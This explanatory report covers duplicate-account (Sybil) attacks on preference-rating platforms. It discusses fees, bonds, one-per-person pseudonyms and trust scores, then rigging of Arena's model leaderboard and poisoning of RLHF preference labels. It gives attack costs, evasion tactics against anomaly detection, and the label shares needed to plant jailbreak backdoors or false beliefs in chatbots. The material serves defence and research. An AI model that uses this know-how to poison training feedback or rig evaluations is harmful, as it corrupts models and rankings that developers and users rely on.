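A fee is hard to set because people differ in how much they can afford. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, α is 0.1, so an average stay is worth at most 10 points. Each unit of the fee costs a poor player the equivalent of one point and a wealthy player 0.01 points. To stop the wealthy player from cheating and paying again, a fee of F must satisfy 0.9 × 0.01 × F ≥ 1, which means at least 111 units. No poor player would pay 111 units to gain 10 points, and any fee they would pay is too low to deter the wealthy player from cheating.

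A $17 fee would also burden some raters more than others. It would be more than an hour's pay for the median US data worker in the Alphabet Workers Union survey, who earned $15 an hour, and many more hours' pay for raters in poorer countries. A company hoping to improve its model's ranking would hardly notice the fee.

A bond is a deposit that the rater loses only if they break the rules. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds in a footnote but prefer fees, because a bond needs a central authority to decide who has broken the rules, and people online may not trust one. A rating platform already makes such decisions. It could also hold back the first $17 a rater earns and release it when they pass the test, so that nobody has to pay in advance and a 60% rater would usually leave with nothing.

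Honest raters who stay and pass would only go without their bond money for a while. But the sequential test wrongly removes 5% of good raters, who would lose their bonds as well as their accounts. The platform would also make money from each removal, which is a serious conflict of interest if it doesn't have to explain its decisions. An independent appeal, or a rule that forfeited bonds go to charity, would reduce this conflict.

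Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is to give each person one pseudonym that they can't replace. An intermediary issues each person at most one of these "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers for a particular setting, such as a group of related websites. People can still use ordinary names, but others have good reason to distrust anyone who does.

A technique called a blind signature keeps the pseudonym private even from the intermediary. Friedman and Resnick explain it with envelopes and carbon paper:

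1. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks the signature and confirms that this person has never had a pseudonym for this setting.
3. The intermediary signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
4. The applicant takes out the signed letter and uses it as proof that the pseudonym is their only one.

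The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which pseudonym belongs to whom, although it might guess from which new name appears soon after a request. In the model, this scheme brings efficiency back to 1 without pricing anyone out. It also limits how many accounts a person can run at once, whereas dues and fees only make extra accounts more expensive. Modern identity credentials have much the same aim.

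The system requires everyone to start with exactly one verified identity, so it excludes people who can't prove theirs. Someone who borrows other people's identities can still get several pseudonyms. People the platform removes by mistake can't start again. If many platforms shared one system, a mistake by one could shut a rater out of all of them, and outsiders could link activities the rater wanted to keep separate.

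### Scores that extra accounts can't raise

Another approach is to let people open as many accounts as they like but calculate trust so that extra accounts don't benefit them. Researchers have mostly studied this in networks where accounts rate one another. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score can do this, but some asymmetric ones can. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping two accounts' names would swap their scores. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, notes that no symmetric score works even if the attacker can add only one extra account.

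*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) includes a short argument that shows how fake accounts can gain trust by copying honest ones. If 100 honest accounts rate one another, and an attacker creates 100 more that rate one another in exactly the same pattern, nothing in the ratings distinguishes the two groups. A symmetric score therefore gives each group the same total, and the attacker gets half of all the trust without any ratings from honest accounts. To prevent this, the calculation has to start from at least one account that the platform trusts for reasons other than these ratings.

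Preference raters usually judge answers rather than one another, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the mirror-image problem described earlier is similar. If every honest rater has a fake counterpart who always gives the opposite label, the platform needs gold questions or other outside evidence to tell which group is honest.

One asymmetric score, max-flow, treats trust like water in pipes. An account's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from a trusted account. Suppose the trusted account belongs to a platform's own expert, who gives Ana 10 units of trust, and Ana gives Dan 3. Dan then opens 50 more accounts and gives each 1,000 units. Any trust that reaches them has to pass through the pipe from Ana to Dan, so none can score more than 3.

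But all 50 can score 3 at the same time, because the method calculates each score separately. If the platform weights votes by these scores, Dan's influence grows from 3 to 153. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman's definition covers only whether a fake account can outscore its owner or overtake someone the owner couldn't. It doesn't cover the combined score of all the fakes, which matters more when a platform adds up votes. To limit that total, the platform would have to make Dan's accounts share the same 3 units.

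Researchers have also disagreed about whether such a limit is possible. In 2011, Seuken and Parkes published a proof that any score meeting three reasonable requirements allows attackers to gain without limit at no cost. The requirements were that:

- a chain of contributions earns some trust
- accounts with no connections don't affect anyone's score
- names don't matter

Stannat and colleagues showed that the result fails once the effort of an attack includes the honest work an attacker does to get connected. Seuken and Parkes agreed. Stannat and colleagues then set a more modest goal of keeping an attacker's gain within a fixed multiple of their honest contribution. *MeritRank* (2022) likewise aims to tolerate fake accounts rather than make them useless.

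*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that buy online services. Its system rates an unfamiliar service by its other customers, counting only those who have also paid services the buyer already uses. To be counted, fake customers therefore have to spend real money at businesses the attacker doesn't own. In the strictest version, a service's trust score can't exceed the amount the buyer has already spent, but many services then tie for first place, so the paper also tests looser versions.

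The best of these methods ranked the service a buyer chose next first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a simple count of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating its ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending, while manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar customers bought cost 0.9%. Preference raters don't normally buy anything from one another, so a rating platform would need some other record that is just as expensive to fake.

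### A rating system with almost free accounts

ERC-8004 is a public system for registering and rating AI agents. It doesn't collect preference labels, but it shows what can happen when new accounts cost almost nothing. It runs on several blockchains (shared public ledgers), and anyone can open an account on one and rate an agent. The only restriction is that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it, but they can get around this by using another account.

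In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the ratings on three blockchains from the system's launch in early 2026 until May 13. They flagged reviewers as Sybils if the first money in their accounts could be traced to the same source. The table also shows how many rated agents had no ratings left without these reviewers, and what it typically cost to raise an agent's average above 90 out of 100.

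| Blockchain | Reviewers | Flagged as Sybils | Agents left with no ratings | Median cost of passing 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Changing an agent's score costs little because most agents have few ratings. An agent with five ratings that average 80 needs five more of 100 to reach an average of 90, but the median agent needed only one. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of changing its score.

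The flagged shares are less certain than the costs. A common source of money doesn't prove a common owner, since a company or a currency exchange can send the first funds to many unrelated people. But Xiong and colleagues found that the largest groups went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and descriptions, which makes independent reviewing unlikely. Some of this activity may not have been promotion. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

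Flagged reviewers wrote 41% of the ratings on Ethereum, where each rating cost the most, compared with 96% on BNB Smart Chain and 93% on Base. This is consistent with higher costs discouraging fake ratings, but three blockchains with different users are too few to show that they do.

ERC-8004's designers did not intend people to rely on the raw average. They warn about Sybil attacks in the specification and leave it to other services to filter reviewers. Xiong and colleagues recommend a default filter that limits the influence of each funding source instead of each account. They also recommend that ratings refer to a real payment or task, evidence that at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain lacked. A limit per funding source would make extra accounts less useful, but it would also reduce the influence of honest strangers who first got funds from the same exchange.

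## How many false votes does it take to move a public model ranking?

Ratings on ERC-8004 were easy to change because most agents had very few. A large public leaderboard has millions of votes, so each one counts for much less. Researchers have used records of real votes from Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, to estimate how many false votes would change its ranking. A few hundred are often enough to move a leading model by one place.

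### A blind vote between two models

Arena hides the names of both models until the visitor has voted, then reveals them and picks a new pair. According to Arena, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from the mode where visitors choose the models themselves. Hiding the names stops people from favoring a brand. It also makes cheating harder, because someone who wants to promote a model first has to work out whether that model wrote either answer.

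On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. The whole site had collected more than 82 million votes by June, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the runner-up by 7 points, which on Arena's scale means visitors would choose it over the runner-up about 51% of the time.

Arena requires a login for direct chat, side-by-side comparisons, images and video. It doesn't list blind text battles as requiring one, so visitors can apparently still vote in them without an account. Since May 2026, the text leaderboard has also counted votes from logged-in users whose direct chats Arena turns into blind battles.

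Arena also discards some of the votes it receives. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes three filters:

- For the most frequent prompts, Arena keeps a limited number of conversations and drops the rest, which removes about 10% of all votes.
- It drops conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes.
- Since September 2025, it has dropped votes from people with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", but it gives no figure for how many.

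In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings barely changed.

### A simulation on 1.7 million votes

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard with 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users. The team included Arena's founders, who supplied the simulation software.

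People can often recognize a model by the style of its answers. The researchers assumed that an attacker could tell with 95% accuracy whether the target model was present. The simulated attacker voted for or against the target whenever they thought it had appeared, and otherwise didn't vote.

The researchers counted votes and interactions separately. An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, whether or not they then vote. The ranking contained 129 models and each battle used two, so a given model appeared in about one battle in 65. The table shows some of the results.

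| Move | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

Huang, Nasr and colleagues write that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. That holds for six of the eight one-place moves they tested among the top five models. The other two took 1,236 and 3,125 votes.

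The 696 votes that moved the second-ranked model to first were only 0.04% of all votes in the dataset, but they equaled about 3.5% of the 20,071 battles that model had appeared in. The third-ranked model was harder to move down, partly because it already had 77,509 votes.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of how the size of the gap and the length of the record combine. If the other models' scores stay fixed, then

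false votes needed ≈ n × p × d

where n is the number of votes the model already has, p is its average win rate and d is the gap in Bradley-Terry units. A gap of 7 points on Arena's scale is about 0.04. A model with 20,000 votes and a 60% win rate would therefore need about 480 false wins to close it. A model with 1,000 votes would need about 24, but luck alone typically moves a score based on so few votes by about 11 points.

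An attacker can move a ranking without recognizing the target model every time. Moving the lowest-ranked model up 50 places took 1,246 votes when the attacker always recognized it and 1,383 when the attacker was right 90% of the time. These counts seem to leave out votes cast by mistake in battles that don't involve the target. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an attacker who submits 45,000 prompts would also vote in more than 2,000 such battles.

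An attack on a new or leading model might take fewer interactions today. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the site may show such models more often than others, which helps their scores settle quickly. An attacker would also wait less for the target to appear.

### What those votes would cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues turn these counts into money with a formula:

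total cost = accounts needed × account cost + actions × cost per action + fixed cost

An action is a vote or an interaction, depending on which the site limits. The number of accounts needed is the number of actions divided by the site's limit per account, rounded up. The researchers estimate the fixed cost of preparing to recognize the target at no more than $440.

The 45,000 interactions that moved the second-ranked model to first would cost about $440 on a site with no limits, because the attacker would need only one account and each action would cost almost nothing.

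If the site allows 100 actions per account, the attacker needs 450 accounts. At $0.50 each, the accounts add $225, for a total of $665. At $10 each, the total is $4,940. A limit on actions therefore gives little protection when accounts are cheap.

The site could instead reject reused prompts or give the resulting votes less weight. The attacker would then have to prepare for each new prompt separately. The researchers estimate that this costs about $2.20 per prompt, so 45,000 prompts would cost about $99,000, compared with $440 for the original 200. For the limit of 100 actions to be as strong a deterrent by itself, each account would have to cost about $219.

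Yet this rule would have the least effect on companies promoting their own models, which have the most to gain. A company can recognize its own model's answers more easily than an outsider can, so promoting that model might cost it far less than $2.20 per prompt. The rule would also discard votes from honest visitors who open with a common greeting or ask a popular question. Arena's filter for frequent prompts is a milder version that keeps some votes for each prompt.

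The formula leaves out the attacker's time and any votes Arena discards without telling the attacker. If Arena discarded half of the votes, the attacker would need roughly twice as many interactions and might not know it.

### Defences that raise the price

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its team on defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on each visitor's activity and a way to look for malicious users. When the paper came out, it was adding logins and another bot test. The researchers don't measure how much logins or limits reduced false voting, so the argument for these defences rests mainly on the cost formula.

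#### Logins and limits

A login can tie each account to an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. Most honest visitors already have one of these and pay nothing extra, while an attacker has to obtain hundreds. The researchers consider this the most effective way to raise the cost of an account. However, people may use the site differently if they are no longer anonymous, and a login that remains optional for text battles does little to stop someone who votes without logging in.

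Limiting each account's activity forces an attacker to use more accounts. The researchers suggest basing the limit on honest users' activity, for example by setting it at the median. In their dataset, the average user cast 3.5 votes, so a limit of 100 would affect few people. A limit at the median would force an attacker to use many more accounts, but it would also cut off up to half of honest users, including the most active ones.

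The period the limit covers also matters. If each account is allowed 100 actions a day instead of 100 in total, 45 accounts can complete 45,000 interactions in ten days. An attacker who takes longer needs fewer accounts, but honest votes keep arriving in the meantime and make the ranking harder to move.

The site can also ask visitors to solve a small puzzle, called a CAPTCHA, before each vote, but an attacker can pay a service to solve them in bulk. Even at one cent each, 45,000 puzzles would add only $450 to the cost of the attack. Honest visitors would have to solve the puzzles too.

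#### Looking for unusual voters

Arena can also compare each person's votes with the way visitors usually vote. The test that Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose works in three steps:

1. Use past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary visitor is to make each choice.
2. Multiply these probabilities to find how likely the person's whole record is.
3. Simulate many ordinary visitors and flag the person if no more than 1% of them have a record as unlikely as theirs.

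The test caught attackers who promoted the target and chose at random in all other battles, but it needs a reasonably long voting record. If ordinary visitors split 70 to 30 on each pair, someone who votes by coin flip would cast about 53 votes, on average, before random voting was 100 times as likely as ordinary voting to produce their record. An attacker with many accounts can stop using each one before then, so the test works partly as another limit on actions per account.

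The test also flags honest users. With a 1% threshold, about 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the dataset would fail by chance even if they all had the same tastes. Users with unusual tastes would fail more often.

A careful attacker can avoid the test by choosing the higher-ranked model whenever the target is absent, which is easy because the ranking is public. The test flags only unlikely voting records, so someone who always picks the higher-ranked model looks even less suspicious than an honest visitor. Spammers who always gave the most common answer got past agreement filters in much the same way. The extra votes also add little to the attacker's work, since moving the fifth-ranked model to fourth took 16,000 to 20,000 interactions whatever the attacker did in the other battles.

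#### Publishing slightly wrong scores

The researchers propose adding random noise to the published scores. Suppose model A is slightly better than model B, but the noise puts B ahead in the published ranking. Honest visitors don't know which models wrote the two answers, so the false ranking can't affect their choices, and as a group they still favor A. Someone who has recognized the models and follows the published order will favor B, and over enough votes that difference makes them detectable.

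More noise made attackers easier to detect in the simulation, but it also moved more models out of their correct places, which is a serious drawback for a leaderboard. Adding noise also conflicts with Arena's policy of releasing some of its voting data so that outsiders can check the scores, because an attacker could use the same data to estimate the true ranking.

None of these defences would stop someone who can afford to hire many real people to cast a few ordinary-looking votes each. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept this and aim only to make attacks more expensive.

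### Votes on other models count too

The simulated attacker in that study ignored almost 99% of battles because the target model wasn't in them. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vote on any pair can affect the target's rank, so ignoring those battles makes attacks look harder than they are.

A model's rank can change because of battles it takes no part in, since the Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together. Suppose model T has often beaten model X. If X then wins more battles against other models, X's score rises. T's past wins over X then count for more, so T's score rises too. T can also move up a place if the model just above it loses to other models.

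Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes, also offline. They used 90% of the votes as the existing record and the rest to simulate other people's votes during the attack. An attacker who used every battle could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of false votes. In one test with roughly 27,000 new votes, Phi-3-small, a small model from Microsoft, rose 15 places, compared with one place under ordinary voting.

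The two studies use the word "vote" differently. Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only votes in battles where the attacker believes they have found the target model, so their 696 votes required 45,000 interactions. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker takes part in, so the right comparison is between their hundreds of votes and the tens of thousands of interactions in the Huang study.

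If an attack takes 500 interactions, a limit of 100 per account means the attacker needs five accounts instead of 450. A rule requiring new prompts, at $2.20 each, adds about $1,100 to the attacker's costs instead of $99,000. A daily cap that stops the slower attack may hardly delay this one.

The comparison isn't exact, though. The attacker has to recognize both models in every battle, which is harder than spotting a single target, and needs a good estimate of how each vote would affect the ranking. Some of the experiments also gave the attacker ideal conditions, with every model's name visible and nobody else voting. Many of the targets were older models far from the top, and the other study found that low-ranked models generally took fewer votes to move. The results therefore don't show that a few hundred votes could take any model to first place.

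### Careless votes and close races

Bad votes can also change a ranking by accident. Zhao, Rush and Goyal, who sort doubtful votes by their cause, found that models could move by up to five places if 10% of votes were of poor quality, whether the voters were apathetic or hostile. Their dataset of about 55,000 votes was much smaller than those in the other two studies, but 10% of it is still several thousand votes.

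Hostile votes do more damage than random ones, as in the goldfish example. But careless votes may be more common, because nobody has to pay the visitors who cast them or open extra accounts. Arena describes its filter for anomalous voters as a way to remove arbitrary votes, which suggests that it was designed to catch careless visitors at least as much as hostile ones.

A handful of votes can be enough to decide a very close race. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and IBM, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

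1. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models.
2. Remove the votes that contribute most.
3. Calculate all the scores again without them and check whether the order has changed.

The last step is exact, so every change they report is real. The shortcut can still miss a smaller set that would have the same effect. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* gives these results:

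| Ranking | Votes removed to change first place | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, model raters | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the first case, removing two votes probably moved GPT-4-0125-preview up to first place, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same model. Both votes recorded losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing a model's losses raises its score. The Decoder reports the opposite, that GPT-4-0125-preview lost first place to the earlier version.

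Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on scores. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it. The researchers used a strong model as a judge, and it rated both votes as unlike what most people would choose. The votes may have been misclicks or sincere opinions, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

The 0.003% figure applies to the two most influential votes. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly leave the ranking unchanged, and an attacker can't delete other people's votes. The top two models were also versions of the same system with nearly equal scores, so the swap is little help in deciding which one a customer should use. The result is a reason not to treat first place as meaningful when the gap is tiny.

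MT-bench's ranking was much more robust, which Huang, Shen and colleagues think is likely because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters. They also found that rankings are more fragile when scores are closer together. Rankings based on model raters were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on people.

The researchers suggest asking voters how confident they are, filtering out poor prompts and having someone review the ratings. Arena already publishes a margin of error with its scores, a simpler protection against reading too much into a narrow lead.

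### A claim of rigging for profit

All of these attacks took place in simulations. In a note in the January 2025 paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena's team wrote that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

Someone later claimed on an online forum to have rigged Arena votes and profited by betting on which company's model would lead the ranking. Commenters put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000. The poster also suspected that companies such as Google were rigging votes, which a commenter speaking for Google denied.

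Commenters said the forum removed the post at Arena's request. They quoted Arena's team as replying that a simple script would not get past its defences and that attackers may not notice when Arena filters out their votes. The team also promised a test to show that this kind of attack fails. Critics pointed out that Arena had not said whether it detected and blocked these particular votes.

Nobody appears to have independently confirmed the author's account. Winning the bets wouldn't prove that the rigging worked, because the model might have come first anyway. Arena could compare the ranking with and without the suspicious votes, but outsiders can't do this unless they know which votes to exclude.

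The claimed profit is at least plausible given the simulated costs. It is well above the $665 that 45,000 interactions would cost with 450 accounts at $0.50 each, but far below the $99,000 it would cost to use a new prompt each time. Arena tells visitors that there is "no payment or external incentive" for voting. Arena itself offers none, but a betting market gives some voters a financial reason to care which model wins, and a company launching a model may have a much larger one.

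## How many false labels does it take to change a trained model?

False labels can also change the models that developers train. Experiments on this usually report the share of labels an attacker has to change. A platform can convert that share into a number of accounts:

accounts needed = share of false labels × total labels / labels allowed per account

Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 false labels in a dataset of 100,000, or 1%. If each account can contribute 200 labels, the attacker needs five accounts. In the earlier example, a price of $17 per account made re-entry unprofitable for the careless rater. At that price, five accounts would cost $85, which is very little for someone who wants to change a chatbot that millions of people use.

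### Damage to the reward model and damage to the chatbot

In RLHF, false labels first affect the reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers during training. The reward model can be badly wrong without the chatbot changing much.

Rando and Tramèr measured both kinds of damage in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They used about 42,500 of Anthropic's public harmlessness judgements and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They simulated a rater trying to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model unsafe only on certain prompts.

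Changing 212 labels, or 0.5%, was enough to cut the smaller reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer on the targeted prompts from 73% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem. Additional false labels had less effect, lowering accuracy on the targeted prompts to 28% when 5% of labels were false and 27% when 10% were.

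The chatbot was harder to change, and the backdoor survived in it only when about 5% of labels were false. When all the false labels concerned one harmful topic, 3% was enough, but the backdoor then spread little to other topics.

One likely reason for the difference is that the attacker neither writes nor labels the answers in the second stage. The chatbot has to produce a bad answer before the reward model can reward it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes the related mathematical point that a flipped label has a predictable effect on the reward model's training, but its effect on the chatbot depends on how the second stage works.

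Some developers skip that stage by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which 0.5% false data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO. The experiments differ in other ways, so the tenfold difference from Rando and Tramèr's result is only a rough guide to the effect of DPO.

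### Targeted and random false labels

An attacker can do more with the same number of false labels by choosing carefully which ones to flip. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in 2023 in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* by trying to make a chatbot give longer answers, which cost more to produce. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on a public safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs with 5% of the labels flipped.

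The random version of the attack flipped labels at random among pairs where the shorter answer had won. The targeted version, RankPoison, selected flips meant to lengthen the model's answers while doing little damage to safety.

| | No flips | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the longer answer | 42% | 46% | 50% |
| Reward model prefers the safer answer | 70% | 70% | 69% |
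| Chatbot's answer is longer than without flips | – | 57% | 73% |
| Chatbot's answer is harmful | 7% | 14% | 10% |

RankPoison lengthened more answers than random flips did, but the random flips did more damage to safety. They nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, although the reward model's safety accuracy hardly changed. Testing only the reward model can therefore miss damage to the chatbot, as well as exaggerate it. Neither method made answers longer with 1% of labels flipped, and RankPoison needed about 3% to do so.

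Attacks with a very narrow goal need the smallest share of false labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a reward model favor one answer that it had originally scored very low. With LLaMA-7B and 30,000 safety pairs, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, worked completely. They then trained a chatbot to favor a randomly chosen answer. It did so 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5%, up from less than 1% before the attack.

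The 0.3% figure is an extreme case because the dataset has relatively few prompts and many identical answers, so a few labels can cover almost everything that resembles the target. Wu and colleagues also ran the language-model experiment only once. When they attacked reward models for Atari games, flipping 5% of labels succeeded at most about half the time.

### Votes from ordinary users

More recent work has studied chatbot feedback buttons, which an attacker can use without being hired as a rater. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. They mixed the attacker's false votes with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using KTO, a method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on single answers.

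When 200 of 2,000 votes were false, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In another test, training on 100 false votes and 10,000 honest ones raised the rate at which the model chose false financial news from 34% to 73%.

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false votes matters more than their share. They suggest that false votes all push the model towards the same claim, while honest votes on other subjects do little to push it back. If so, collecting ten times as much honest feedback would not force the attacker to open more accounts.

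Rando and Tramèr's results suggest instead that the share of false labels matters more than the total. When they trained a chatbot for two rounds on data with 3% false labels, the backdoor was weaker than after one round with 5%, even though the two rounds included more false labels in total. The two results may both be right, because honest raters rarely vote on an invented animal, but many of their votes concern safety and would counteract an attack on safety in general.

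The product attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. With up to 5,000 votes, 40% of them false, the model didn't repeat the false facts and news. With 5,000 false votes out of 10,000, it repeated them in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to teach and appeared in 60% of answers after 200 false votes. Under DPO, the model chose the false claim about the animal in only about 11% of multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which seems to overstate the similarity, since the figure under KTO was 65%.

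All these experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading chatbots. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between the two model sizes they tested, but those sizes cover only a small range.

### From labels to accounts

The table converts the results into accounts, assuming a limit of 200 labels or votes each.

| Experiment | Share | False labels | Accounts |
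|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, reward model | 0.3% | about 90 | 1 |
| Hillel and colleagues, multiple choice | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 0.5% | 212 | 2 |
| Wu and colleagues, chatbot | 1% | about 300 | 2 |
| Rando and Tramèr, chatbot | 5% | about 2,100 | 11 |
| Wang and colleagues, chatbot | 3% | about 9,900 | 50 |

Rando and Tramèr suggest that falsifying 5% of the labels might be impractical for a real attacker. That would be true if each person had one account, but 11 accounts at $17 each would cost only $187.

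However, these are minimum numbers of accounts for the attacks as tested, because the researchers mostly edited finished datasets. Their false labels never had to pass a platform's entry test or a gold question. An account that gives only false labels would usually fail both. An account that labels falsely one time in ten and carefully otherwise looks like a rater who is 90% accurate, but it contributes only 20 false labels out of 200. At that rate, the 1,000 false labels in the first example would take 50 accounts instead of five.

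Attackers in the experiments could also choose labels from across the dataset, whereas a platform usually decides which pairs a rater sees. If each pair gets one label and an attack depends on 90 particular pairs out of 30,000, someone who controls half of all the accounts would see only about 45 of those 90. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who could see and change only part of the data, but only in games and robot control. They found that the attacks' success declined fairly slowly as that part shrank.

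Collecting several labels per pair makes an attack harder. With three labels on each of 100,000 pairs and a majority vote, an attacker must supply two of the three labels on a pair to be sure of the result. If the platform assigns pairs at random and honest raters always agree, changing 1% of the results takes about 89 accounts instead of five. The protection is weaker on matters of taste, such as the goldfish poems, where two honest raters disagree 39% of the time. When they disagree, a single false label decides the result.

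Rando and Tramèr's attacker had an unusual advantage, because the same person wrote each prompt and judged the answers. They suggest giving these jobs to different people, but didn't test this. An attacker with 5% of the accounts would then get both jobs on only about 0.25% of pairs. To get both jobs on 5% of pairs, the attacker would need about 22% of the accounts. If each account writes 200 prompts and judges 200 pairs, that means 48 accounts instead of 11.

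### Filtering and robust training

A developer can try to remove false labels before training. Wu and colleagues tested one filter that removes unusual-looking data and another that removes the labels the reward model fits worst. They also tested ALIBI, which adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it. None of the three had a significant effect on the language data with 0.3% of labels flipped. ALIBI helped in two of three robot tasks, but attacks that flipped 10% of labels still often succeeded.

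Another option is to keep every label but limit how strongly an implausible one can affect training. One simple version uses CrowdBT's formula and assumes every rater reports the wrong answer 10% of the time. Suppose the model gives answer A a 95% chance of winning and a rater picks B. That label pushes the scores with a strength of 0.95 in ordinary training and 0.27 in this version. A label for A weakens much less, from 0.05 to 0.04.

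*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) compared several training methods as the share of flipped labels rose. Ordinary DPO deteriorated quickly, and three existing robust methods did moderately better. The paper's own method, FA-DPO, did best by estimating how likely each label is to be wrong. But robust training can do little if nearly all the labels on a subject are false, because the model then learns to treat the honest ones as implausible.

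Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate how much flipping each label would affect training in the simplified models they study. Their method removes the pairs with the largest possible effect, without trying to identify which labels are false.

The method was tested on 160,000 pairs based on Reddit posts, with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attack flipped the labels on the most influential pairs, the method cut the model's drift from 0.155 to 0.018. A drift of 0 means the model behaves the same as one trained on honest labels. Against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen behavior, removing pairs reduced drift by only 9% beyond what a standard penalty on large changes had achieved.

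At 200 labels per account, flipping 30% of that dataset would take 240 accounts. Yang and colleagues describe this as a severe stress test, and found that with fewer false labels the defence can do more harm than the attack. *TPO* (2026) also tests robust training with 10–40% of labels flipped. Most of the successful attacks described above needed 5% or less, so good results at these high shares are weak evidence of how well a defence would work against those attacks.

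The method of Yang and colleagues also needs an upper limit on the number of false labels. If the developer sets the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method removes good data. Yang, Lyu and colleagues likewise assume a limit on the attacker's budget when they prove, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, that their defence for training on live feedback works. Account policy can help to set that limit. If a developer expects at most ten hostile accounts and allows each account at most 200 labels, the limit would be 2,000 false labels.

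None of these studies measured the effect of limiting how many labels each person contributes. By the formula, cutting the limit from 200 labels to 20 would raise the number of accounts needed in the first example from five to 50. But collecting 100,000 labels would then take 5,000 raters instead of 500. If each good rater needs about 13 gold questions to pass the sequential test, those questions would make up 39% of their answers, compared with 6% under the 200-label limit.

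## Does checking identity keep duplicate accounts out?

Platforms check identity by tying each account to something most people have only one or two of, such as a phone number, a passport or a face. Most honest newcomers already have what they need, so they can easily open a first account. Keeping duplicates out depends on how hard it is to open a second account after using up one's own details. Identity checks can make this much harder, but they work less well against accounts that one person opens and another uses.

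### What a second account costs

The table ranks the common checks roughly from the cheapest to get past to the most expensive.

| Check | What a second account needs | Honest people it can shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Another address | Almost nobody |
| Phone | Another number for a few minutes | People who share a phone |
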